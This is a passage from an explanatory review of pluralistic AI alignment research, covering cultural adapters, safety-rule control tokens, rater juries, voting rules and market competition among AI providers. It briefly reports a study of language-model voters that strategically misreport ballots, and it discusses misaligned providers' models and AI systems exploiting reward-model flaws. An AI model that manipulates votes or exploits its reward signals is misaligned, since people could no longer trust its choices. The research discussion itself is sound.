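For open-ended questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each method's answers against those of the untrained Qwen3-8B. CuMA won 78.2% of comparisons on Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries, and 76.8% on PRISM, which links conversations to detailed user profiles. Full fine-tuning won 68.5% and 65.2%, and persona prompting won 58.5% and 57.0%. GPT-4o also supplied the reward during CuMA's training, which could have inflated its scores. But a version that learned from people's recorded choices instead won 77.5% and 74.5%, so this overlap explains little of the result.

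Five researchers reviewed 100 cases and chose CuMA 74% of the time, close to GPT-4o's 78%. This is less reassuring than it looks because they judged whether an answer reflected the values that the World Values Survey attributes to the user's culture, rather than giving their own preferences. An answer could therefore pass without suiting the user.

CuMA also coped well with some unseen groups. The researchers held back certain combinations of attributes, such as age, gender and education, within countries included in the training data. CuMA's accuracy fell by 2.54 points, to 48.10%, while the other trained methods lost between 7.66 and 14.54 points. This helps to rule out the possibility that CuMA had merely memorised individuals, but it doesn't show that the system can represent a country or religion missing from its training data.

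Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict how particular people would rate texts for offensiveness, politeness and similar qualities. Demographic profiles improved predictions for people the model had seen in training, mainly those whose unique mix of attributes identified them. For new people, the profiles added almost nothing. These tasks were about how people perceive a text, though, and country and religion may well be more useful for predicting answers to a values survey.

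### Lower entropy is not better representation

*CuMA* presents entropy as direct evidence that its method prevents mean collapse. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options. It was about 1.38 for single-adapter baselines and about 1.17 for CuMA. The paper interprets this difference to mean that CuMA concentrates probability on a culturally specific answer, while the baselines spread it more evenly.

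But people with the same profile disagree. The residents' 50/30/20 split on car-free streets has an entropy of 1.03 (with natural logarithms). The model's 90/10/0 answers have a lower entropy, 0.33, but misrepresent the residents. To represent people with the same profile accurately, CuMA would need an entropy close to that of real respondents, but the paper compares its entropy only with that of other models.

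Fine-tuning can easily make a model's answers too uniform. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) trained six small models on World Values answers from 14 countries. All six became more similar to the people they were imitating, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but their answers became nearly uniform. Real respondents used an average of 3.61 options per question, while the fine-tuned models used between 1.06 and 1.71. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, nearly all the fine-tuned models chose "Do not trust very much" every time, although 53.8% of people had answered "Trust somewhat". Such a model could look successful if it were judged only by accuracy and entropy. Separate adapters don't guarantee variety either. In *PLURAL* (2026), country-specific adapters kept only 18–30% of the spread between countries.

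CuMA's lower earth mover's distance is better evidence than its entropy figures, because confidence in the wrong answer would usually increase the distance. CuMA probably represents the survey answers better than its rivals, but the entropy figures add little support for this. The paper also reports more varied word pairs in CuMA's open-ended answers, which shows variety in vocabulary rather than in values.

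### Safety rules as control tokens

An internal module can also be much smaller than an adapter and serve a single purpose. *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each safety rule its own control tokens. A control token is a list of numbers in the format the model uses internally for words, but it doesn't have to correspond to a word. To activate a rule, the system places that rule's tokens before the user's request. The base model's weights never change. With Llama-3.1-8B, five tokens per rule come to about 20,500 numbers.

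The researchers tested rules against five topics that might be unsuitable for minors: addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex. They chose requests that ordinary models answer, so any refusal had to come from the rule. They trained the model to refuse requests that fell under an active rule and, for all other requests, to keep its word probabilities close to what they would have been without the tokens.

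| Active rules | Correct refusals, written instructions | Correct refusals, MOSAIC | Wrongful refusals, MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | 99.8% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 99.8% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 51.7% | 100.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 44.5% | 100.0% | 1.8% |

The rules combined well only because the researchers trained them in combination. When they trained each rule alone, correct refusals were around 50% with two active rules and 33% with three, about what one would expect if only one rule worked at a time. This is a problem for communities that want to write their rules independently. Adding rules one by one partly solves it. When the researchers trained tokens for new topics while keeping the old tokens fixed, correct refusals stayed above 99%.

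MOSAIC's parts are much easier to identify and remove than CuMA's. Their task is also easier, because every rule requires the same action, so two active rules can never contradict each other. Rules for different communities could conflict. If one community wanted frank answers about alcohol and another wanted none, someone would still have to decide whose rule applies.

### When a profile selects the values

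An operator can sensibly use age to activate a rule for minors, because the rule is about age. Choosing someone's values by their age, religion and country is different, because many 55-year-old Thai Buddhists, for example, disagree with most others in that group about something.

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in seven models that received profiles in the prompt, using 1,000 people's real answers to 55 World Values questions. Profiles improved the average match with individuals in five of the seven models. But for 80.8% of people, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the centre of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. A random member of the same group would be closer to the centre than that person about 50% of the time.

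Some of this is unavoidable, because anyone who knows only a person's profile does best by guessing near the group's average, and few people match that average. CuMA's router has the same limit, since the profile and the conversation are its only information about the user. The limit matters less for predicting survey results than for advising one person.

Replacing the profile with a conversation about careers or investments reduced the pull towards the group in all seven models, and for GPT-5.1 the figure fell to 32.4%. Zhong and colleagues see this as a way to preserve individuality. But GPT-5.1 matched individuals slightly less well than when it had no information about them, so its answers moved away from the stereotype without getting closer to the person's own.

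Profiles may also be incomplete, wrong or unavailable for privacy reasons, as *CuMA* acknowledges, and its own profiles include religion and ethnicity. *CALM* (2026) instead extracts cultural signals from the input text, so users don't have to supply a profile, but the system may still infer their culture incorrectly.

A more promising option is to describe people by their values. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model read some of a person's past ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. On four large datasets, these descriptions kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings. Demographics generally added little, except on a survey of US political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive. Sorting people into a few groups by value description also predicted their ratings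 better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. A router could use these descriptions instead of age and religion, and users could read and correct them. But the system would first need some of the user's past judgments, and a written summary of their values may be even more sensitive than their age or country.

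## Juries of models that vote on an answer

A router or a set of population weights determines how much each group counts while the model is producing its answer. In a jury, simulated raters vote on finished answers. Advocates of juries accept that someone will lose when people disagree, but they want the outcome to follow from a rule and a list of jurors that anyone can inspect.

### Why make the rule visible

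Pooled training implicitly applies the Borda count, at least under ideal conditions. However, developers often reduce the ratings of each pair of answers to the majority's verdict before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that the model then ranks answers by the Copeland rule instead, which counts how many one-on-one majority contests each answer wins. The two rules sometimes choose different answers, so this seemingly routine data cleaning can change which answer wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes similar unexamined rules in learned auctions and ranking systems.

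Hidden aggregation can also fail in a way that no ordinary voting rule would. Even if every rater prefers one answer to another, a pooled reward model may give the preferred answer the lower score. This can happen because a single set of parameters has to fit all the comparisons at once, and fitting the others better may mean getting this pair wrong. Halpern and colleagues construct cases where this happens, but their proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

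Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should choose the voting rule openly, with help from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. They expect this to give a broader group of people a say and to make the result easier to accept. The vote can take place during training, when a panel ranks each set of answers and a voting rule merges the rankings before the reward model learns from them. Or the system can simulate a vote every time someone asks a question. Both methods make the rule explicit, but only voting on each question lets an operator change the jury without retraining the model.

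### Jury Learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) popularised the idea with a design for a classifier that decides whether an online comment is toxic. Developers usually ask several people to label each comment and train the classifier on the majority's label. In the paper's dataset, two raters of the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time, so the majority label often overrides many people's judgments. A classifier can instead predict that, say, 40% of people would call a comment toxic, but a moderator still wouldn't know who those people are.

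Jury Learning predicts how each rater in its dataset would rate a comment. The dataset has 107,620 comments, each with five toxicity ratings from 0 (not toxic) to 4. The 17,280 raters also reported their gender, race, politics and other attributes. The model takes in numerical summaries of the comment, the rater's groups and the individual rater, and combines them much as a streaming service does to predict how much a particular viewer will like a film.

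An operator then fills twelve seats by describing who should sit in each, for example a Black woman or a conservative. The system draws real raters who fit the descriptions, predicts how each would rate the comment, and averages the predictions. A different draw could give a different average, so the system repeats the process 100 times and takes the median of the averages. If five draws gave averages of 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.6, the median would be 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, so the verdict would be "toxic". The median would be the same if the highest average were 1.3 instead of 2.6. The operator also sees what share of the juries reached each verdict.

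The software can search for the smallest change in how jury seats are divided between groups that would reverse a decision. Suppose members of one group would rate a comment's toxicity at 0.5 on average and members of another at 1.6. With eight seats for the first group and four for the second, the average is 0.87 and the comment is not classified as toxic. Moving two seats from the first group to the second raises the average to 1.05, and the comment is classified as toxic. A user whose post a platform has removed could learn a lot from this search.

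The full model predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier and 0.81 for a version given only the raters' groups. Group membership therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement, which fits the evidence that little can be inferred about a particular person from their demographic profile. The full model's error also varied less between groups. It was 0.65 for Black raters and 0.62 for Asian raters, while the standard classifier's was 1.12 and 0.83.

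### What the moderators changed

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 people who moderate online communities, mostly on Discord, to design juries for an imaginary social network, and 16 of the juries were usable. In the original data, the average panel was 74% White. On the moderators' juries, about three-quarters of the jurors were non-White, 2.9 times the original share. The share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times the original, a large multiple because the dataset contained very few of them.

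These juries reached a different verdict from the standard classifier on 13.6% of comments on average. Those comments were more contested, with pairs of raters disagreeing about them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest. Jury Learning predicted the ratings of individual jurors in these more diverse juries with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier.

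The error figures are good evidence that the system represents the chosen jurors better than a pooled classifier does, although the pooled classifier gives only one rating per comment and so could never match jurors who disagree. The 13.6% figure is harder to interpret because the comparison changed both the model and the jurors. Jury Learning was also more accurate at predicting the average rating of panels of ten ordinary raters from the dataset (an error of 0.27 against 0.41), so some verdicts would probably have changed even if the moderators had kept the original make-up. Running Jury Learning with seats in the dataset's own proportions would have separated the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the jurors.

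The study does not show that the new verdicts were better, since people disagree about what a better verdict would be. The prediction error of 0.62 is also large relative to the threshold of 1. Averaging twelve rough predictions reduces the error, unless they all err in the same direction.

### Nine jurors and three answers

An average and a threshold are enough to classify a comment as toxic or not, but the voting rule matters more when a chatbot has many possible answers to choose from. Suppose nine jurors rank three answers to the question about car-free streets. Answer A supports a broad expansion, B supports an expansion with exemptions, and C supports keeping the present access. Four jurors rank the answers A, B, C, three rank them C, B, A, and two rank them B, C, A.

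| Rule | What it counts | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First choices only | A 4, C 3, B 2 | A |
| Instant runoff | First choices; the weakest answer drops out and its votes move to the next choice | B drops out; C 5, A 4 | C |
| Borda | Two points for each first place, one for each second place | B 11, A 8, C 8 | B |
| Copeland | One-on-one majority contests won | B 2, C 1, A 0 | B |

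The same nine ballots can produce any of the three answers, depending on the voting rule. Plurality chooses A, even though five jurors rank it last and it would lose head-to-head to either alternative. Instant runoff chooses C, because it eliminates B for having only two first-place votes, without counting the seven jurors who rank B second. B wins under the other two rules, although few jurors like it best. If the aim is an answer that most people can accept, B is the obvious choice, but someone who wants the chatbot to take a clear position might object to it.

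Borda and Copeland don't always agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes an election with 21 voters and four candidates, A to D. Candidate C beats every rival one-on-one, including B by 11 votes to 10. Yet B has the higher Borda score, 44 to 38, because all 21 voters prefer B to D and only 14 prefer C to D. A candidate who beats every other one-on-one is called a Condorcet winner, after the 18th-century French mathematician who thought such a candidate should be elected. Scholars still disagree about whether he was right. The economist Eric Maskin, in a primer for the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government, argues that rules that elect the Condorcet winner are more democratic than plurality, runoff or ranked-choice voting.

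### What a rule can and cannot guarantee

No voting rule can have every property people want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets out four conditions that sound reasonable. A rule should work for any coherent set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. No single person's preferences should always decide the outcome. The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule that always produces a consistent group ranking can meet all four.

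Designers usually give up the last condition. Plurality voting violates it in the nine-juror example. With all three answers on the ballot, A beats C by 4 votes to 3. Without B, C beats A by 5 to 4, although no juror's ranking of A and C has changed.

Arrow's result matters less when the answers lie along a line and each juror prefers answers closer to its own position. An odd-sized jury then always has a Condorcet winner. The nine jurors fit this pattern, with B in the middle. Jurors' opinions may not fit it when a question mixes several concerns, such as cost, safety and religious freedom.

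Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which one majority prefers A to B (12 to 11), another prefers B to C (13 to 10), and a third prefers C to A (15 to 8). These majority preferences form a cycle, even though each voter's own preferences are consistent. Borda chooses C and instant runoff chooses A. Ranked pairs, which gives priority to larger majorities and ignores any that would complete a cycle, chooses B.

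The system could also choose an answer at random, using the maximal lotteries that Halpern and colleagues describe. A maximal lottery gives each answer a probability such that no other set of probabilities would win more votes on average. For the 23 voters, the probabilities are about 27% for A, 64% for B and 9% for C. This is not distributional pluralism, because the lottery always chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one. The nine jurors would therefore get B every time, even though only two of them rank it first.

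Other guarantees are possible, though not all in the same rule.

| Property | Plurality | Borda | Instant runoff | Copeland | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Never chooses an answer that loses every one-on-one contest | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Near-duplicates of one answer cannot change the result for the others | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
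| If two juries separately choose an answer, the combined jury does too | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

No rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can guarantee the property in the last row. That property may matter a great deal to an operator who wants to run separate juries for several regions and then merge them, but an operator whose chatbot writes many similar answers has more reason to worry about near-duplicates.

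Every reasonable rule also gives people an incentive to misreport their preferences in some situations. Under instant runoff, two of A's four supporters could pretend to like B best. A would then drop out and B would beat C by 6 to 3, which they prefer to C winning under honest voting. Numerical ratings are also easy to exploit. In an example by Conitzer and colleagues, one rater gives an answer 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6, for an average of 5. If the first rater says 0, the average falls to 4, closer to what that rater wanted. The median stays at 6 either way. Jury Learning's median of averages only partly protects against this, because someone who exaggerates still moves the average of every jury they sit on.

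A reward model doesn't plan its vote, so manipulation has to start with the people whose choices train it. General-purpose language models used as jurors may be able to manipulate the vote themselves. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) tests such models by giving each one its preferences, everyone else's ballots and the voting rule. One version of the prompt emphasizes the importance of honest voting, while another instructs the model to cast whichever ballot produces the best achievable winner.

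### Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses these rules to choose among whole answers and adds a way to replace jurors as values change. Freedman imagines that the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name, had built an AI with their own values. If people still used that system today, its outdated morality would hold them back. Retraining would fix this, but developers may put it off because it is expensive.

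Training a separate reward model for every juror would also be expensive. Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment (APA) instead uses a small set of shared reward bases, each of which scores an answer in a different way. A person's reward model is then

R_n = w_n V

where V stands for the shared bases and w_n is a list of weights showing how much person n cares about each. With six bases, a juror is six numbers. The system learns the bases and the weights together from a large set of comparisons that records who made each choice. Freedman allows negative weights, so one juror can dislike what another likes.

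The experiment used six moral concerns as its bases: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. One candidate answer supports equal rights for women without conditions. Its scores on the six concerns, in that order, are 2, 2, −1.5, 0, −1.5 and 0. A typical 16th-century traditionalist in the simulation has weights of 0.5, −1.0, 0.8, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2, and so values the answer at

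0.5 × 2 − 1.0 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 − 1.2 × 1.5 = −4.0.

A typical 21st-century progressive values it at 5.1. For an answer saying that God set men over women, the figures are 7.2 and −3.6.

A language model writes a range of candidate answers to a user's question. Each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule chooses the one the user sees. Freedman's default is instant runoff, because language models tend to produce clusters of similar answers. When values have shifted, new participants make a small number of comparisons. The system calculates their weights without changing the bases, then adds the new participants to the pool of jurors. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons per person were enough to estimate that person's weights.

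### The simulated centuries

Nobody has preference data from the future, so Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the past. Three groups represented the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, and each group contained two factions. A jury had 30 members, either all from one century or ten from each. Freedman drew each type of jury 200 times. The table shows the most frequent winners.

| Question | 16th century | 20th century | 21st century | Mixed jury |
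|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should women have the same rights as men? | No, God set men over women | They have earned the vote through war work, and should get it in orderly steps | Yes, without conditions | The 16th-century answer under plurality and instant runoff; the 20th-century one under Borda and Copeland |
| Should marriage be lifelong, with the husband in charge? | Yes, he governs his household as a king does the realm | Yes, he has earned the final word by providing, but should listen | No, though the rules chose different versions | The 16th-century answer under plurality and instant runoff; the 20th-century one under Borda and Copeland |
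| Should the state punish witches? | Yes | Yes | No, though the rules chose different versions | Yes |

All four voting rules agreed in seven of the nine cases with jurors from one century, but in only one of the three cases with a mixed jury. With mixed juries, as with the nine jurors above, the rules that depend on first choices favoured the answer with a solid block of supporters, and the other two favoured a compromise. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that the choice of rule can determine whether a chatbot supports women's right to vote. The draw of jurors also mattered, since on women's rights each rule's usual winner won only 55–67% of the mixed draws.

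We can learn little from the differences between the centuries because Freedman set each group's weights by hand and, as Freedman acknowledges, that choice largely determined the winners within each century. The tests of the method itself were also easy. After 20 comparisons per person, the estimated weights ordered 86–91% of answer pairs correctly, but the simulated people chose by the same formula that the system used to interpret their choices. Real people would follow that formula less closely. Freedman also chose the bases instead of learning them from data, so the experiment didn't test a difficult part of the method. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the answers, and two separate copies of it scored them.

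The simulated jurors are modeled with moral priorities but no beliefs about the world, so an answer that stressed loyalty, authority and purity could win their votes regardless of its factual assumptions. In the witchcraft case, the simulated 20th-century jury usually chose an answer calling it the magistrate's "plain duty" to punish those who consort with evil spirits. Few 20th-century judges would have agreed, mainly because they didn't believe in witches. A reward model trained on real choices might pick up some of people's beliefs about the world, but this simulation cannot show whether it would.

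### How far behind the jury can fall

Old jurors would hold the system back if they stayed for ever. Freedman therefore describes a sliding-window jury, which recruits N people at each time step and drops them after ω steps. A theorem limits how far the values of this jury can be from those of the current population:

distance ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2

The distance is the earth mover's distance between the two sets of weights, ignoring their overall size. Estimation error comes from getting individual jurors' weights wrong, and sampling error from having a limited number of jurors. In the last term, δ is the most the population's values can move in one step. The newest jurors are up to date, those from one step earlier are out of date by at most δ, those before them by at most 2δ, and so on, so the average is at most (ω − 1)δ/2. If δ is 0.02 a year, a five-year window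 adds at most 0.04 and an eleven-year window at most 0.10.

A longer window also brings in more jurors, which reduces sampling error, so the best window is of intermediate length. But the error falls slowly as jurors are added. With six bases, the rate that Freedman cites implies that halving the guaranteed limit on sampling error takes more than 32 times as many people.

The theorem gives operators a sensible way to think about when to recruit, but they would have to guess δ, and it assumes that recruits are a random sample of the population. It also measures only values that the fixed bases can express. Most importantly, a jury can be close to the population and still choose a different answer. If one of A's four supporters among the nine jurors switched to ranking C, B, A, plurality would choose C instead of A.

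### Who fills the seats

A visible rule doesn't help much if one person quietly chooses the jurors, as the operator does in Jury Learning. When explaining their choices, 13 of the 16 moderators said they wanted diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. But three based a group's influence partly on whether they expected it to find the comments toxic, and choosing jurors for their likely verdict decides the outcome before the vote.

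Gordon and colleagues recommend that platforms publish the make-up of their juries and let the public try other juries. They also suggest a process for contesting the exclusion of jurors, as lawyers can in American courts. These are good safeguards, but they depend on the platform's cooperation. Gordon and colleagues worry that a platform could use a jury to avoid taking a position and then blame the jury for unpopular decisions.

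Conitzer and colleagues would take the choice of jurors away from the operator. A lottery could select a representative group, as it does for citizens' assemblies, or the people affected could elect representatives or delegate their votes. So far, developers have mostly hired raters through crowdsourcing companies. Most democratic voting rules treat voters alike, but Conitzer and colleagues note that a designer might want to give more weight to experienced raters, or less to raters who influence one another. Unequal weighting seems reasonable for a medical question, but for a moral question it would bring back the dispute that the jury was supposed to settle.

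However they are chosen, the jurors are simulations of people who never see the case. Unlike members of a real jury, these people cannot discuss it, hear evidence or change their minds. They may not know that a system is voting in their name. Gordon and colleagues think dataset creators may have to warn raters that others could recover their private attributes.

### Who writes the candidate answers

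Jurors can choose only among the answers they are given. In APA a language model writes those answers, and Freedman regards it as a safety advantage that the jury makes the final decision. Freedman also argues that a whole jury's flaws would be harder for a model to exploit than a single reward model's. The experiment doesn't test this, and APA's jurors all use the same bases, so a flaw in one of the bases could affect most jurors at once.

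Whoever writes the options still has considerable power, because an answer that nobody proposes cannot win, and adding a paraphrase of an answer can make it win. Suppose the language model adds a paraphrase of A to the nine jurors' ballots, and every juror ranks it just below the original. With four answers, first place is worth three Borda points, so A now wins with 17 points to B's 16, even though A loses one-on-one contests with both B and C. Under instant runoff, the paraphrase drops out and C still wins.

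Freedman included near-duplicates in the experiment on purpose, including three versions of the 16th-century answer on women's rights. They were a weak test because the raters gave one version a higher score for loyalty, so jurors who valued loyalty all preferred it and the duplicates hardly split the vote. Halpern and colleagues describe another remedy, giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. This requires someone to define resemblance, and people on opposite sides of a moral dispute may well disagree about which answers are essentially the same.

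Letting jurors propose answers would reduce the language model's power, and raters already write sample answers for training. Having more than one winner would also reduce it. Conitzer and colleagues suggest rules that select, for example, three answers that together represent the voters well, which the chatbot could present as a list. The nine jurors wouldn't have to settle for B, because the vote would produce an Overton answer.

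Conitzer and colleagues also ask whether people who disagree need a joint decision at all. A group that cannot agree on a restaurant can split up, and communities could likewise build separate AI systems from their own feedback. But they add that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that separate systems with different goals could come into conflict.

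## Markets of differently aligned models

People who don't need a joint decision could each choose their own AI provider, which would avoid the argument over weights and jurors. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that users can do well even if no provider shares their values.

In their example, a doctor consults AI models about diagnosis and treatment. Each model's owner has ties to a drug company and wants patients to recover, but also wants the doctor to prescribe that company's drugs, so every model is misaligned. But each drug has only one maker, so if all the relevant companies are in the market, their commercial preferences cancel out and the average of their interests matches the doctor's. Under certain assumptions, competition then gives the doctor nearly the same results as a model built only to serve her would.

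Providers' interests might also average out to roughly the user's because they all try to align a model with the user and miss in different directions. With ten possible actions and ten possible states of the world, the paper's formula requires 415 independent attempts to be 95% sure that the plain average is within 0.1 of the user's interests, on a scale from 0 to 1, for every combination of action and state. Better-chosen weights might reduce that number, but few markets have anywhere near 415 independent developers.

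### The market alignment condition

The user has to choose an action a, such as a prescription. How good the action is depends on the state of the world y, such as the patient's illness. The providers' models have information about y that the user lacks. Her utility u(a, y) measures, from 0 to 1, how well things turn out by her own standards. Each provider i has its own utility Uᵢ(a, y), which depends on what the user does and not on whose model she uses. On this view, a drug company cares how much of its drug doctors prescribe, whoever recommended it.

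The market alignment condition is the assumption that a user's interests can be approximated by a non-negative weighted mix of the interests of the available AI providers. In symbols, there are weights wᵢ of zero or more, adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. The constant is harmless because adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change anyone's preferences. The number ε is the largest error the mix makes anywhere. Nobody has to know the weights, and some can be zero, so a new provider with strange interests can't break the condition.

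Suppose b is 0.1 when the doctor prescribes drug X and 0 otherwise. One provider wants u + b. The other wants u − b, perhaps because it sells a rival drug. With equal weights,

½(u + b) + ½(u − b) = u

and ε is 0. Now suppose the second provider also profits from drug X, a little less than the first, and wants u + 0.8b. Any mix of the two gives

w(u + b) + (1 − w)(u + 0.8b) = u + (0.8 + 0.2w)b

and since w can't be negative, at least 0.8b remains. Weights of −4 and 5 would remove the bias, but a negative weight would count the first provider's gains as the user's losses, and the argument for competition doesn't work with those.

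If drug Y is better than X for some patients by 0.09, the second provider would rather the doctor prescribed Y, because X is worth only 0.08 extra to it, so it has a reason to give more honest advice than its rival. If Y is better by only 0.05, both providers prefer X and neither gains by correcting the other. Competition can therefore reduce the bias from 0.1 to 0.08 but no further, and a third provider with ties to the maker of X would help only if its ties were weaker than theirs. The case for markets depends heavily on how far real models share biases.

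### Why the user loses at most 2ε

Collina and colleagues prove their most general result for what they call the best-AI selection game. Each provider first commits to a model, which fixes how it will respond in any conversation. The user then picks the model she would do best with on average and uses it for every decision. The providers are in equilibrium if none could do better by changing its own model while the others kept theirs.

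Let V be the user's average utility in equilibrium, and V* what she would get from a perfectly aligned model with the same information. The theorem is that V is at least V* − 2ε. The proof starts by supposing that V < V* − 2ε.

Any provider could then switch to the perfectly aligned model. The user would choose it, because V* is higher than anything else on offer, and she would act in the same way whichever provider had made the switch. In equilibrium no provider gains from switching, so for each one

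E*[Uᵢ] ≤ E[Uᵢ]

where E* is the average with the aligned model and E is the average now. Multiplying each inequality by wᵢ and adding them up gives

Σ wᵢE*[Uᵢ] ≤ Σ wᵢE[Uᵢ].

The market alignment condition implies that the left side is at least V* − c − ε and the right side is at most V − c + ε. The constant c cancels, leaving V ≥ V* − 2ε, which contradicts the starting assumption. So if the user were doing badly enough, at least one provider would profit by offering her the aligned model.

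In the example with the shared bias, the mix overvalues drug X by 0.08. A constant of −0.04 splits that error evenly, so ε is 0.04 and the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.08. This equals the bias that competition cannot remove.

The proof assumes that every provider could build the aligned model if it wanted to, so it applies to companies that are unwilling to serve the user but not to companies that don't know how. Collina and colleagues suggest that the players, instead of being companies, could be AI systems whose training has gone wrong. These systems would have to be able to recognise what the user wants and adopt it strategically.

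The providers also have to take one another into account. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge's utility is 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor benefits only from convictions and the defence lawyer only from acquittals, but their utilities add up to the judge's. If each advises as if the judge would hear nobody else, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer says "innocent" about every innocent defendant and half the guilty ones, which makes the judge just willing to acquit. The judge's average utility is then 5/3, the same as from convicting everyone. If the two lawyers instead compete to be the judge's only adviser, each can win the judge back by being slightly more informative than the other.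 The only stable outcomes are those that give the judge an average utility of 2.

Two other theorems cover a user who consults every model before acting. One gives the same 2ε bound, provided that a perfectly aligned model could teach her exactly which action is best. The other allows for a user who makes mistakes but chooses better actions more often than worse ones. It also assumes that what she knows and what the models know mostly overlap, so that neither is useless without the other. These assumptions sound more realistic, but the guarantee is extremely loose. With two possible actions and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires about 120 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee that the user's estimates are within 0.1 of the truth. Real conversations may do far better than this worst case, though the theorem doesn't show this.

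### Testing the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of models could match a user better than any single model. They used 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset and film ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. For each dataset, they had GPT-4.1 write 100 variations of a prompt describing an ordinary person, giving them up to 100 simulated providers. They fitted the mix's weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest.

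| | ETHICS | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| The "user" | GPT-4.1-mini, told to judge as an everyday person | The average human rating of each film |
| Fall in squared error, weights adding up to 1 | About 52% | About 71% |
| Fall in squared error, any non-negative weights | About 52% | About 75% |
| Models with a weight above zero, any non-negative weights | About 18 | About 26 |

The falls are relative to the best single model, with all 100 models available. Squaring exaggerates differences, so a 52% fall in squared error means that the typical error fell by about 31%. On MovieLens, the plain average of all the models did worse than the best single model, so the result depended on finding good weights.

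The ETHICS test is weak evidence about human values. The user and the providers were all GPT-4.1-mini with different prompts, so the test mainly shows that mixing cancels out differences in wording. Results were similar in a second version with more distinct providers, based on six prompts for personas that included a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a social justice advocate. MovieLens has real human ratings, but its "user" is the average of everyone's ratings, and pluralists object to that kind of averaging.

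The third test compared the answers of nine language models with those of individual people. It used four surveys from OpinionQA, the set of US survey questions also used to test *Modular Pluralism*, and 50 randomly chosen people for each survey. On all four surveys, the best non-negative mix of the models had a lower average error than the best single model, and the error generally fell as more models were added.

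Some of this improvement may have little to do with values. As with the averaging in *Modular Pluralism*, mixing models can lower the error by making overconfident answers less confident. When the weights don't have to add up to 1, fitting can also lower the error by shrinking them all towards zero. That may be why this version usually did at least as well as the constrained one.

The theorem is about what providers want users to do, but all three tests measure the answers that models give. A company's model could match a user's opinions closely even if the company wanted her to spend more money. The tests also measure average error, while ε is the worst error over every action and state.

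Collina and colleagues then simulated the selection game, using three small tables of utilities with five or six providers each. They invented two of the tables. In the third, the providers were fans of different film genres and the user was the average viewer. Each provider began with the model that would suit it best without competition. Providers the user hadn't chosen then looked for changes that would benefit both themselves and the user, until none could find any.

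The theorem guarantees the user a minimum utility, and the simulations show how much better she might do. In most cases she did better, though in some the worst equilibrium gave her exactly the minimum. Going from one provider to two usually brought a large improvement, which is encouraging for markets with only a few companies.

### Many users with different values

The game so far has one user with one set of values, so it does not yet involve pluralism. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend it to many users and find that the outcome depends heavily on whether providers can treat users differently. In the personalised game, a provider can offer each user a different model, as a chatbot that remembers past conversations could. In the anonymous game, each provider offers everyone the same public model. Collina and colleagues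 include open-weight models, which anyone can download, in the anonymous game.

An example based on their proof shows the difference. Two users each try to guess a number from 1 to 10. A correct guess is worth 1 to the user, a wrong guess 0, and declining 0.2. Both providers know the number. Provider 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 guesses correctly and 2/3 if user 2 declines. Provider 2 gets 1/3 if user 2 guesses correctly and 2/3 if user 1 declines.

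Suppose both providers offer public models that reveal nothing. A blind guess is worth only 0.1 on average, so both users decline, and each provider gets 2/3. If one provider's model revealed the number, both users would learn it and that provider would get only 1/3. Neither provider has a reason to change, so the users get 0.2 when they could have had 1.

With personalised models, provider 1 can gain 1/3 by telling user 1 the number without telling user 2. Provider 2 does the same for user 2. Both users now get 1, while each provider ends up with 1/3, half of what it had when neither revealed the number. Collina and colleagues compare this to a 1988 result by the economists Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives, who showed that competing firms can end up charging lower prices when they set a separate price for each customer.

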